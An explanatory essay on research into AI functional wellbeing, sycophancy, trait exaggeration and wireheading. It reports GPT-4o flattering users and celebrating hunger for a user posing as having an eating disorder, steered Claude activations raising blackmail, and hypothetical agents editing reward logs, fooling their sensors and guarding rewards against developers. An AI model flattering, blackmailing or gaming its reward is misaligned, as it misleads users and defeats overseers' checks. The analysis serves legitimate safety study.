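A test on language models did use stimuli much stronger than ordinary ones. The Center for AI Safety's 2026 paper *AI Wellbeing*, whose first author is Richard Ren, tried to measure what it calls functional wellbeing. This is the degree to which an AI system behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, whether or not it is conscious. The researchers searched for "euphorics", inputs that models would prefer to almost anything else.

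In *Do bots feel bad?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2026) describes how the researchers measured preferences. They put two conversations into a model's input, formatted as if the model had taken part in both, and asked which experience had made it "more happy / less sad". The model had to answer A or B. They did the same with images and audio clips, and tested 56 models in all.

From many such answers, the researchers estimated a score for each experience with a method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each experience has an average value μ and a spread σ, because a model does not always rate it the same way. In the standard form of the method, the chance that the model chooses A over B is

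P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. If A has an average of 2, B has an average of 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model chooses A about 92 percent of the time. If the average for A rises to 4, the figure is 99.8 percent. Against a weak alternative, then, a choice can hardly distinguish a good experience from an extraordinary one, so an extreme stimulus needs strong competitors.

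The models answered consistently enough for these scores to predict their choices well, and larger models were more consistent. On the Center for AI Safety's published scale, zero marks the estimated boundary between good and bad experiences. Conversations about positive personal reflection scored +2.30, coding +0.70, tedious tasks −0.33 and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules −1.63. Thanking a model raised its score, so the imaginary tutor's preference for warm thanks at least resembles something researchers have measured.

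To make the euphoric images, the researchers used a form of activation maximization on pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. In a forced choice, a model assigns each answer a probability that changes smoothly with the pixels, so the method can raise that probability by adjusting the pixels in small steps. Text is harder to adjust this way because there is nothing halfway between two words, so the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to reward passages that a model preferred in hypothetical comparisons. In both cases the training signal came only from the model's choices, not from any description of what a pleasant image or text should contain.

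The two methods produced very different results. A euphoric text for Qwen 2.5 72B lists comforts that a person would recognize, including sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. The euphoric images look like fine-grained noise to people, but models described them as kittens and baby pandas, a smiling woman with a laughing baby, or a blue-skinned Buddha in a garden full of animals. The images are like the gull's rod, because an observer who knew what the models usually liked would not have guessed that these would appeal to them. The text is closer to the alien's guess of honeyed bear fat, a concentrated mixture of things known to be popular.

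The Center for AI Safety newsletter *New Research on AI Wellbeing* reports that models preferred inputs about cozy afternoons to ones about curing cancer. In what the researchers call contrived settings, models also chose the euphoric text over saving a human life. These comparisons test the stimulus against strong alternatives, as the method requires. But a model asked what makes it happier could pick the cozy afternoon without thinking it more important than a cure. A person might honestly say that an afternoon by the fire felt nicer than reading about a medical breakthrough. Choosing the text over a life is more troubling, although choosing in a hypothetical dilemma is different from letting someone die.

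The optimized inputs also changed measures that the researchers had not optimized. Models reported feeling happier, and their replies became more positive. An image optimized for a high preference score may only exploit a quirk of that score, a problem known as the optimizer's curse, and a second measure can show whether the effect is broader. The Center for AI Safety takes the agreement between measures as evidence that they reflect one underlying property. The evidence would be stronger if the measures were less alike. The choices and the self-reports both come from questions about happiness, so an image that a model mistakes for kittens could raise both.

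### From choosing a stimulus to seeking it

The euphorics are good evidence that language models can respond more strongly to artificial inputs than to ordinary ones. They are weaker evidence that a model would seek out such inputs, because the researchers had to search for the images, with access to the model's internal calculations, and the models only chose among finished options. An image optimized on one network may also exploit peculiarities that another network doesn't share.

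A test with repeated choices would come closer to showing whether a model seeks out an exaggerated cue. Suppose a model picks among several options without seeing in advance what each leads to, and one leads to a euphoric image. If the model kept returning to that option after learning what it led to, it would be doing something the gull chicks were never tested on. But the test could show how strong the preference is only if the model had to give something up to choose the image. A model with nothing else to do might return to the image because it is slightly preferable to the alternatives, or because that option seems to be the one the test is about.

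Texts would allow a better test, because a language model can write its own. Suppose the tutor has an hour to prepare a lesson and a private notebook where it can write anything. If it stopped preparing and filled the notebook with grateful messages from imaginary pupils, it would be producing a detached cue instead of doing its task. If each message was warmer than any in its training, the cue would also be exaggerated. Researchers could tell the tutor in some trials that its preparation counted and in others that nothing depended on it, then compare how often this happened. They would have to avoid mentioning happiness, so that the tutor was not just following a suggestion.

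The Center for AI Safety reports that models actively try to end bad experiences when they can. This is some evidence of avoidance, and it comes from what models do rather than from their answers to questions about feelings. But avoiding unpleasant conversations is a different tendency from seeking ever more pleasant ones. The avoidance also has a simpler explanation, since developers train models to decline abusive or harmful requests, and ending the conversation is one way to decline.

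The researchers report that the euphorics did not reduce the models' capabilities, and they present them as a practical way to make AI systems happier. So receiving an exaggerated cue need not interfere with a model's work. The prediction, however, is that an AI agent would neglect its work to obtain such cues. Testing that would require letting the agent control how much of the cue it receives.

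### Pleasure, preference, judgement or role-play

Williams asks whether these experiments have found anything like pleasure. He concludes that the euphorics study by Ren and colleagues and two other studies all identified internal states that vary systematically with what a model reads. The evidence from the euphorics study includes an analysis of twelve models whose weights are public. Using internal activity recorded before the models were asked to compare anything, the researchers predicted their choices correctly 82.9 percent of the time, compared with 84.6 percent for predictions based on the choices themselves. The models' answers therefore drew on information that was already present before the question was asked.

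But Williams argues that information of this kind need not be pleasure. A model might want certain inputs without finding them pleasant. It might judge that one conversation was better than another, as a person can judge that one disaster was worse than another without being in pain. Or it might keep track of how the character it plays would feel, as an actor does. He says the missing evidence concerns motivation. Pleasure normally moves an animal to get more of whatever caused it, or to prolong the feeling, while displeasure moves it to stop. In his view, the three studies show that the internal states affect behaviour in various ways, but provide less evidence of this particular effect.

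The difference between pleasure and preference matters little to whether agents would pursue exaggerated cues. A tutor that wants warm thanks will work to get them whether or not they feel good. Pleasure without wanting would be less of a concern, because a tutor that enjoyed thanks might still do nothing to get more. Williams notes that in mammals, pleasure and wanting can occur separately and depend on different brain networks.

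A tutor that has only learned to judge which conversations a person would call happy will pick the warmest thanks on a questionnaire and then go back to teaching algebra. A tutor that wants thanks would give the same answer, so a forced choice between finished options can't distinguish judgement from preference. The private notebook test could, because a tutor that merely judges warm thanks to be pleasant has no reason to write any.

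Role-play is a harder case. Language models learn to play an assistant with a certain personality, and one playing an assistant who loves being thanked might seek thanks because that character would. If an AI tutor seeks thanks instead of teaching algebra, the pupil still learns no algebra, even if the tutor was only playing a role. But a role can change with the instructions. If the tutor stopped seeking thanks when its developers told it to be a strict examiner, the behaviour would be easier to correct than a preference that persisted in every role.

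Some findings from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggest that role-play is a real possibility. As Williams recounts, Sofroniew and colleagues identified patterns of activity in one of these models that correspond to 171 emotions. The model used the same patterns for the assistant, the user and characters in stories, and the researchers found no significant set reserved for the assistant's own emotions. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model more likely to blackmail someone who stood in its way. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely, so the effect did not depend simply on whether the emotion was good or bad. A pattern that the model uses for everyone in a conversation can influence what the assistant does without being the assistant's own desire.

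### A maze with gold and mold

The third study that Williams discusses is closer to the game experiments, because the researchers themselves trained the model to value a cue. Han and colleagues (2026) had a small language model navigate a maze described in text. Each square contained one of three emojis, which the researchers call gold, mold and path. Gold earned a reward, mold a penalty and path a very small penalty per step. The model never saw those names, and the researchers chose emojis with no good or bad associations.

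After training, reaching gold and reaching mold produced nearly opposite patterns of activity in the network. The gold pattern also appeared when the model correctly answered unrelated questions, such as math problems. When Han and colleagues strengthened the mold pattern, the model backtracked and refused more often and reported less confidence in its answers. Strengthening the gold pattern had the opposite effects. Each pattern had the same effects in a copy of the model that had never been in the maze, which suggests that training had linked the emojis to an existing representation of how well a task was going.

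So an arbitrary symbol can come to activate a general signal of success, as we would expect if agents learn to value cues that accompanied reward. The experiment doesn't show whether a stronger symbol would activate the signal more, or whether the model would make an extra effort to reach one. Han and colleagues could easily check this in their maze by stopping training and adding a few squares that contain three gold emojis in a row but give the same reward as squares with one. If the model took a longer route to reach those squares, even after seeing that they gave no extra reward, it would be giving up reward to pursue an exaggerated cue.

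## Caricature, when one rewarded trait crowds out the rest

The game agents mostly earned reward for one thing, such as touching a coin or opening a chest. Chatbot developers reward several traits at once, including accuracy, helpfulness and a pleasant manner, and measure each imperfectly. One trait can then grow beyond what anyone wanted and crowd out the others.

### Two traits and one score

Suppose the algebra tutor writes replies of exactly ten sentences, each of which either praises the pupil or explains the algebra. If p sentences praise and the other 10 − p explain, the reply is worth

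Q = √p + 3·√(10 − p).

Because of the square roots, each further sentence of one type adds less than the one before. The best reply has one sentence of praise and nine of explanation, and is worth 1 + 9 = 10. Training on an accurate measure of Q would favour that reply.

Now the developers add thumbs-ups to the score. Suppose each sentence of praise earns the same number of extra thumbs-ups. The score becomes Q + w·p, where w is the weight the developers give thumbs-ups. The table shows which reply scores highest at each weight.

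| Weight w | Sentences of praise | Sentences of explanation | What the reply is worth (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 10.0 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 7 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 3.2 |

Explanation counts as much in the last row as in the first, but it disappears because praise keeps earning thumbs-ups at the same rate and the reply has only ten sentences. Longer replies would leave more room for both, but some traits conflict directly. A tutor can't both agree with a pupil's wrong answer and correct it.

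The training process does all the exaggerating here, and the tutor doesn't need to want anything or compare any replies.

A trait can also grow within a conversation if each message pushes the next a little further in the same direction. An agent might also seek out a stronger cue than any it met in training. Only this last behavior would fit the sugar analogy, since people go out of their way to get sweets.

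### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

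OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals for things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This corresponds to raising w in the tutor example.

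This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and described thumbs-ups as an ordinary part of how OpenAI teaches its models. The added signal may therefore have been a new use of data that OpenAI already relied on. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, thought it was the first time the company had used such a reward. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes him as calling any use of thumbs-up data risky, because he doubts anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong.

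OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and gave more weight to the good results. The trial relied on thumbs-ups, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it partly used the same measure that had probably caused the problem. A trial of the tutor with w = 1 would likewise show thumbs-ups rising, even though explanation had fallen from nine sentences to two.

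GPT-4o became more agreeable at the expense of honesty, and the training process is the most likely cause. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that the model looked for chances to flatter, or for users who would respond more warmly than those in training.

### An impulse, or what training rewarded

In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares interpret such flattery as an impulse like the squirrel's hoarding. On the same page, they also claim that models are learning to do whatever makes people press thumbs-up. These claims differ, because a model with an urge to flatter would keep flattering a user who disliked it, while a model that wanted thumbs-ups would stop.

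Another part of the supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, offers further guesses, which it acknowledges are speculative. ChatGPT might be pursuing a particular type of user satisfaction, or an upbeat rhythm in users' replies, but the supplement says a mixture too peculiar for anyone to guess is more likely. Its main evidence is again that chatbots encourage deluded users, against the chatbots' own stated advice. It also considers a less worrying explanation, that a model hours into a conversation has trouble using what it knows in other contexts.

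On the rival reading, the model simply did what its training rewarded, as Pope argued about people and ice cream. The added signal raised the score of agreeable replies, so the model wrote more of them. The timing fits this reading, since the flattery increased with the update and OpenAI removed it by restoring the old version. But the same reward could also have created an impulse to flatter, which restoring the old version would have removed too. The flattery of vulnerable users doesn't show which reading is right either, because someone who hears that his delusion is a brilliant discovery may well press thumbs-up, the same response that was rewarded in training.

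Some definitions of sycophancy assume a motive. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly pursue[s] human approval". But a reply that pleases the user looks the same whether the model was pursuing approval or had only learned a habit of writing such replies.

Researchers could distinguish the readings by freezing the model's weights and changing its situation.

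| Situation | Habit of flattering | Impulse to flatter | Pursuit of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user warns that compliments will earn a thumbs-down | Probably continues, if training included few such users | Continues, perhaps in disguise | Stops |
| The model can review a user's poem or do a more useful job with nobody to praise | No particular pull towards the poem | Chooses the poem | Chooses whatever it expects the user to like best |
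| The user asks a dry question about tax | Answers it, perhaps with a compliment | Steers towards the user's achievements | Looks for whatever would please this user |

The warning about compliments can show whether the model is after approval, but it can't distinguish a habit from an impulse. Letting the model choose its task is more informative, because a model that flatters out of habit has no reason to turn down useful work for a chance to flatter. If the model also gave up more work to flatter a user who would welcome more extravagant praise than any user in training, it would be seeking an exaggerated cue. OpenAI reported no such test in its two statements.

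### OpenAI's goblins

A stranger case began with GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose 175 percent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" rose 52 percent. The words mostly appeared in metaphors.

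OpenAI traced the habit to a feature that let users choose a personality. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI examined, that reward scored responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than responses to the same problem without them.

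OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Yet during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without those instructions. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in training. The reward makes goblins more common in the model's responses, and developers reuse some of those responses as training examples, which makes the model even more likely to mention goblins. A small tendency can grow quickly this way. If 2 percent of responses mention a goblin and each round of training multiplies that share by 1.5, it reaches about 15 percent after five rounds.

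OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had already started training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor although it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction not to talk about goblins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant (quoted in Willison, 2026).

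The goblin case is the clearest evidence here that training can exaggerate a trait, because OpenAI found the specific reward responsible and nobody had asked for goblins. It is a weaker example of caricature than the flattery case, because a passing mention of a goblin takes up little of an answer and OpenAI does not report that accuracy or helpfulness suffered. There is also no sign that the model sought out goblins, as it might have by steering users towards fairy tales. OpenAI describes a figure of speech that kept turning up in answers about other things.

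### Two copies of Claude

The best-known case of drift within a conversation involved two copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other, with no person taking part. Anthropic describes these conversations in the model's system card (2025), which reports the company's tests of the model. The researchers gave the copies little more than a line such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They went on to thank each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had moved on to the theme of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or almost empty messages.

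Anthropic counted words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, about 96 times on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic called the end point a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state where conversations tend to settle from different starting points, and said it had not intentionally trained the model to do this. In automated evaluations that gave the model a specific task or role, the same drift appeared within 50 turns in about 13 percent of cases.

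The set-up can explain much of the escalation. Each copy answers the other's last message, so nothing stops a slight tendency to reply more warmly than one's partner from compounding. If every message were 10 percent more effusive than the one before, effusiveness would roughly double in seven turns and grow about 17-fold in thirty. A person in the conversation would usually interrupt this by asking about something else. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the drift to games of Chinese whispers with AI art, which usually end in grotesque caricatures. A bias too small to notice in one picture can build up over the chain and dominate the last picture.

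Anthropic also let the copies end the conversation at any point. The copies stopped after about seven turns, usually after the philosophy and the thanks but before the spiritual stage. This is evidence that they weren't working towards bliss, but it isn't conclusive, because neither copy had any experience of what happens over thirty turns.

When the researchers showed Claude the transcripts, it described the conversations as positive and joyous and said they should continue. But Claude might say the same of many other friendly conversations, and approving of a transcript doesn't mean Claude steered the conversation towards its ending.

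Conversations between copies of later models end differently. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports 200 conversations for each of several models. The blissful ending occurred in 32 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 and disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Claude Opus 4.6 ended 57 percent of its conversations by exchanging single emojis. Mythos Preview ended 55 percent of its conversations by discussing, coherently but in circles, why the copies could not finish. The models sometimes began by inventing a small task to do together, but they dropped it within a few turns. These endings probably don't reflect what the models wanted, since that would mean Mythos Preview wanted conversations about being unable to stop.

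The pattern extends beyond Claude. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven language models debate 20 controversial topics. When copies of one model debated each other, the endpoint depended more on the model than on the topic. Debates between different models usually ended somewhere between the points each model reached when debating itself. This would happen if each model was pulling towards a preferred state, but also if each had its own slight bias in how it answers.

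Training influences where conversations between copies of a model drift. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026) tested several stages of OLMo, a language model whose intermediate versions are public. At one stage of training on example answers, every conversation between copies became a loop of identical messages. Early in reinforcement learning, the copies discussed physics and biology, but by step 2,300 four of their five conversations had turned into quiet meditation. The same post found that copies of GPT-5.2 tend to design procedures. One conversation that began with feeling busy but unsatisfied had produced a branching decision system by turn 22, even though the system prompt forbade frameworks and decision trees. This could reflect a preference, or a writing style too ingrained for an instruction to suppress.

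A commenter on the post compared the models to someone who eats every potato chip in the bowl, though he would realize if he thought about it that he is full and each chip makes him feel worse. Each chip leads him to the next, and he never planned to empty the bowl. Researchers could test whether the models are caught in a similar loop by telling Claude how its long conversations with itself end, then letting it choose between another one and a useful task. If it gave up the task and stayed for all thirty turns when it could have left after seven, that would be evidence that it seeks these conversations, because a model that had only been caught in a loop would have no reason to start another.

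## World models and wireheading

An agent that wants something and can predict where its actions lead may behave very differently depending on whether it values a sensation, the object that causes the sensation, or the reward signal it received in training. Better predictions help it get whichever of these it values, so a good world model does not by itself make the agent pursue the intended goal.

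### Three robots that look the same in training

Suppose a robot cleans an office at night. A program counts the dirty patches in the robot's camera image, subtracts the count from 20 and writes the result in a log. During training, this score was the robot's reward. Tonight the floor has 20 dirty patches. The robot can clean all night, hang a cloth over its camera, or open the log and type in a number, and it correctly predicts the result of each.

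| Action | Dirty patches on the floor | Dirty patches in the picture | Score in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean all night | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Cover the camera | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Edit the log | 20 | 20 | 1,000,000 |

A floor robot values a clean floor, so it cleans. A picture robot values a spotless picture from its camera, so it covers the camera with a cloth. A score robot values a high number in the log, so it types one in. All three have accurate beliefs. If they could not reach a cloth or the log during training, all three would have cleaned equally well and earned the same scores.

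Covering the camera and editing the log are both wireheading. For the picture robot, the blank picture is also a detached cue, because it no longer indicates a clean floor. The floor robot has no reason to wirehead, but it could still pursue an exaggerated cue. It might lock the office doors to keep everyone out, so that the floor stays cleaner than it ever was in training.

### The delusion box

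Ring and Orseau worked out which agents would choose to deceive themselves in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. The agent programs the box, which can replace anything the agent would otherwise observe. They compared four agents with different aims, all resembling AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer could finish its calculations.

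The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. If P is the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r is the average reward it expects without using it, then trying the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would always give full reward. So trying the box is certain to be better once P is above 1/(2 − r). If the cleaning robot were this kind of agent and earned an average of 0.9 by cleaning, it would switch to the box by the time it was 91 percent sure the box existed. If it earned only 0.5, 67 percent would be enough.

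The goal-seeking agent gets credit when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and more credit the sooner this happens. It uses the box because faking the observations is quicker than doing the work. The prediction-seeking agent gets credit for predicting its next observation correctly, so it has the box produce monotonous observations. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It gets credit for observations that rule out theories of the world, and it can't learn anything about the outside world from a sequence it programmed itself.

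These results depend on how Ring and Orseau defined the agents' aims. The three agents that deceive themselves value only what they observe, so deceiving themselves doesn't conflict with their aims. The results therefore show what the picture robot and the score robot would do, but not whether training would produce either of them. Ring and Orseau also argue for most of their claims without full proofs.

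They add that wireheading need not make an agent passive. If something in the world can rewrite the agent's program, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box may behave as if it cares only about survival. It already has the maximum reward, so all it can do is protect that reward. The score robot might likewise type in its million and then guard the log against its developers.

### Valuing the world through a model

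Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to build something like the floor robot. His agent first learns a model of its environment, including the parts it can't see. It then assigns utility, a number for how good an outcome is, to the states in the model instead of to its observations. The utility of a history h of actions and observations is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q)·u(h, z),

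where q is the learned model, z is one possible course of hidden events, and the sum covers all of them. If the robot assigns 1 to a clean floor and 0 to a dirty one, its utility is simply the probability that the floor is clean. It might predict a probability of 0.95 after cleaning and 0.01 after covering the camera. It makes these predictions before it acts, using a model that includes the fact that cloths do not remove dirt, so it gains nothing from a picture that would look clean afterwards.

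Hibbard compares this to his own concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they really are. Watching a film gives him false observations without changing his beliefs about the dogs.

In one of his two worked examples, the agent uses a sensor to observe a true-or-false variable in its environment. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts the next value. An agent that watches its sensor knows three of every four values in advance and guesses the other, so it averages 0.875 points per step. It could overwrite the sensor reading with any value, but it would then lose track of the variable and average only 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone.

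This solves the delusion box problem for agents with such a utility function and a good model. Hibbard acknowledges that he offers examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents. In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he also points out that an inaccurate model can cause simpler disasters. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

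An agent that is still learning what it should value can also cheat by shifting the evidence towards goals that are easier to satisfy. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes this from direct wireheading, which Hibbard's approach addresses. Suppose the robot learns from people's complaints how clean they want the office. If it blocked the complaints, it might conclude that people are content with a dirty floor. A careful design would have to stop the robot from counting silence it caused as evidence that people are content.

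Hibbard's agent also starts with a description of what to value, written by its designers. A trained network has no such description in its code. Training may leave it with something that works like a preference for clean floors or for pictures of clean floors, and we can't determine which from Hibbard's argument.

### Finding the right variable

Even if designers could write the description, it would have to pick out the right part of the agent's model. Hibbard's utility functions begin as specifications, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent matches to structures in the model it has learned. Hibbard accepts that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking.

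The AI researcher John Wentworth explains the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People value things they infer, such as a stranger's happiness, and they want the stranger to actually be happy, not just to believe that the stranger is. But "happy stranger" is a variable in a person's model of the world. To act on that person's values, an AI system has to find what the variable corresponds to in reality or in its own model. Sometimes the variable doesn't correspond to anything, as when someone values the happiness of ghosts.

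Wentworth gives an example of a system that confuses the variable with people's estimate of it. The system shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give low ranks to worlds where they notice mass graves, usually in news photographs. The system may conclude that people prefer killings that stay out of the news.

The cleaning robot's model might contain separate variables for visible marks, grams of dust, shine and the absence of complaints. These could change together throughout training. If the robot comes to value shine, it might wax the floor until people slip on it, even though its model represents the waxed floor correctly. Valuing the world through a model rules out covering the camera to get a clean picture, but the robot could still pursue exaggerated cues. A flawed estimate of cleanliness adds to the risk, because a planning robot tends to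 find the plans that its estimate overrates.

A capable robot might well understand what people mean by "a clean floor" and be able to explain why a waxed, slippery one is no good. But understanding the phrase doesn't make the robot want what it describes. The score robot would also need to understand it, if only to predict when its developers will check the office.

The system also can't always avoid the problem by adopting the person's own model, because people's models are often wrong and would lead it to predict badly. Its own, better model might not contain the variables people care about. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that the system should learn how people want it to handle such cases, since people regularly discover that things they value don't exist as they imagined. This seems sensible, but it gives the system one more human preference to identify correctly.

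### When the robot's concepts change

A goal that fits an agent's world model can also stop fitting when the model changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that has no clear-cut atoms, it can no longer evaluate that goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model.

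De Blanc tested a remedy on a toy problem in which an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then learns that it has five. De Blanc's program searched for a translation between the two models that let each reproduce the other's predictions about movements and observations as closely as possible. The best result from ten runs matched the right-hand ends of the two corridors, so the goal carried over as hoped. It split the new corridor's middle position about equally between the old corridor's two middle positions.

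In this example, the new model was only slightly larger than the old one, and both ends looked the same as before. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. A cleaning robot might face a harder case when it learns about bacteria. Its old model divided the floor into clean and dirty patches, but in the new one every patch has bacteria on it. The robot could keep treating visible dirt as what matters, or it could decide that no floor it has cleaned was clean and soak the office in bleach every night. In the second case, a better understanding of the world would lead the robot to pursue an exaggerated version of the cue it learned.

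### A small confusion of means and ends

Developers can also reward a step towards a clean floor. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a slight confusion of means with ends can lead to the worst possible behaviour. The paper's example has three states, presented here as stages in the cleaning robot's work.

The robot spends most of its time waiting for the office to empty, which earns nothing. At each step there is a 1 percent chance that it can move on and fill its bucket, which gives a reward of -1. It can then stay beside the full bucket or wash the floor. Washing earns 100, and the robot then has to return to waiting. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them waiting, and earns 99, or 0.97 per step.

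The value of a state includes the rewards the robot can expect afterwards. A full bucket has a high value because a washed floor comes next, even though filling the bucket earns no reward. The table shows what happens when the reward function mixes 97 percent true reward with 3 percent value.

| State | True reward | Value, compared with waiting | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
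| Full bucket | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Washed floor | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

With the mixed reward, a full round earns 1.0 per step, but standing beside the full bucket earns 1.9, so the robot that maximizes mixed reward fills its bucket and never washes the floor. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get. With these numbers, the robot stops washing the floor once value makes up slightly more than 2 percent of the mixture. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect if the final reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

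Such mixtures can arise when developers learn a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. A supervisor may choose the clip that ends with a full bucket because she expects a washed floor to follow. The usual method assumes that she compared only what happened in the clips, so it assigns reward to the full bucket itself. In the extreme case, where the clips show single steps and the supervisor judges them entirely by what they lead to, the method learns the value function and treats it as the reward.

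Marklund and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Its learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung instead of going on. Finishing the level would have ended the game and the supply of reward. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that treats compulsive handwashing. If its reward function credits each short period in which a patient resists the urge, it may keep producing these short periods without curing anyone, because cured patients stop coming.

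The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of the confusion to be too strict for real settings. The danger depends on the agent being unable to return often to the states that people really want, while being able to linger in states that usually lead to them. A robot that could wash another floor straight away would have much less reason to stand beside its bucket.

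The robot with the bucket resembles the game agent that collected more keys than it could use. But the game agent had learned a habit that no longer earned it reward, while the robot is doing what earns it more reward, and it can predict that the floor will stay dirty.

### Does training make an agent want reward?

People who worry about wireheading often have an agent like the score robot in mind. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning doesn't produce such agents by default. In his view, reward changes the agent, but the agent need not want reward, even though textbooks describe the aim of reinforcement learning as maximizing it.

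His own example is similar to the cleaning robot. A person presses a button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as "if there is rubbish ahead, pick it up". These computations respond to rubbish, not to the button. Later the agent learns that the button exists and what it does, but its training has given it no reason to press it. If it is still learning, it has a reason not to, because pressing would train it to press more and collect less rubbish.

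One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that care mainly about it.

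Turner also rejects an argument based on proofs that some learning methods find the policy with the highest reward. Those proofs assume that the agent explores enough to discover where the reward is. A person who never tries cocaine does not become addicted to it, even though taking it would be rewarding. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands what pressing it would do.

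Turner accepts that an agent could come to want reward. Someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may come to seek reward more often, because the reward strengthens that thought too. He expects capable agents to have some weaker desires for reward.

The case against him is strongest for agents that understand how their training works. Suppose the camera can't see under a rug. A floor robot loses points by spending time cleaning there, while a score robot and a picture robot both ignore the area, so this flaw alone doesn't favour the score robot over the picture robot. But if the counting program also counts chair legs as dirt in some rooms and misses pale stains in others, each mistake makes some simpler goal less reliable. A robot that aims at the score can adapt to all of these mistakes if it can figure out how the scoring works.

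Turner himself noted that broad training might strengthen thoughts about reward, because they would help with both solving mazes and writing sonnets, while more specific habits would help with only one. He wrote that he had not yet analysed agents that begin as language models. Such a model has already trained on a lot of text about reward before reinforcement learning, so it may already have thoughts about reward that this training could strengthen. He later limited the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards without learning a model of the environment. An agent that plans by searching for actions with the highest predicted reward does aim at reward, by design.

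Turner is therefore right that the definition of reinforcement learning does not imply that trained agents will want reward. How often they do is an empirical question, and his argument about the button is less reassuring for a model that thinks about how its work will be scored.

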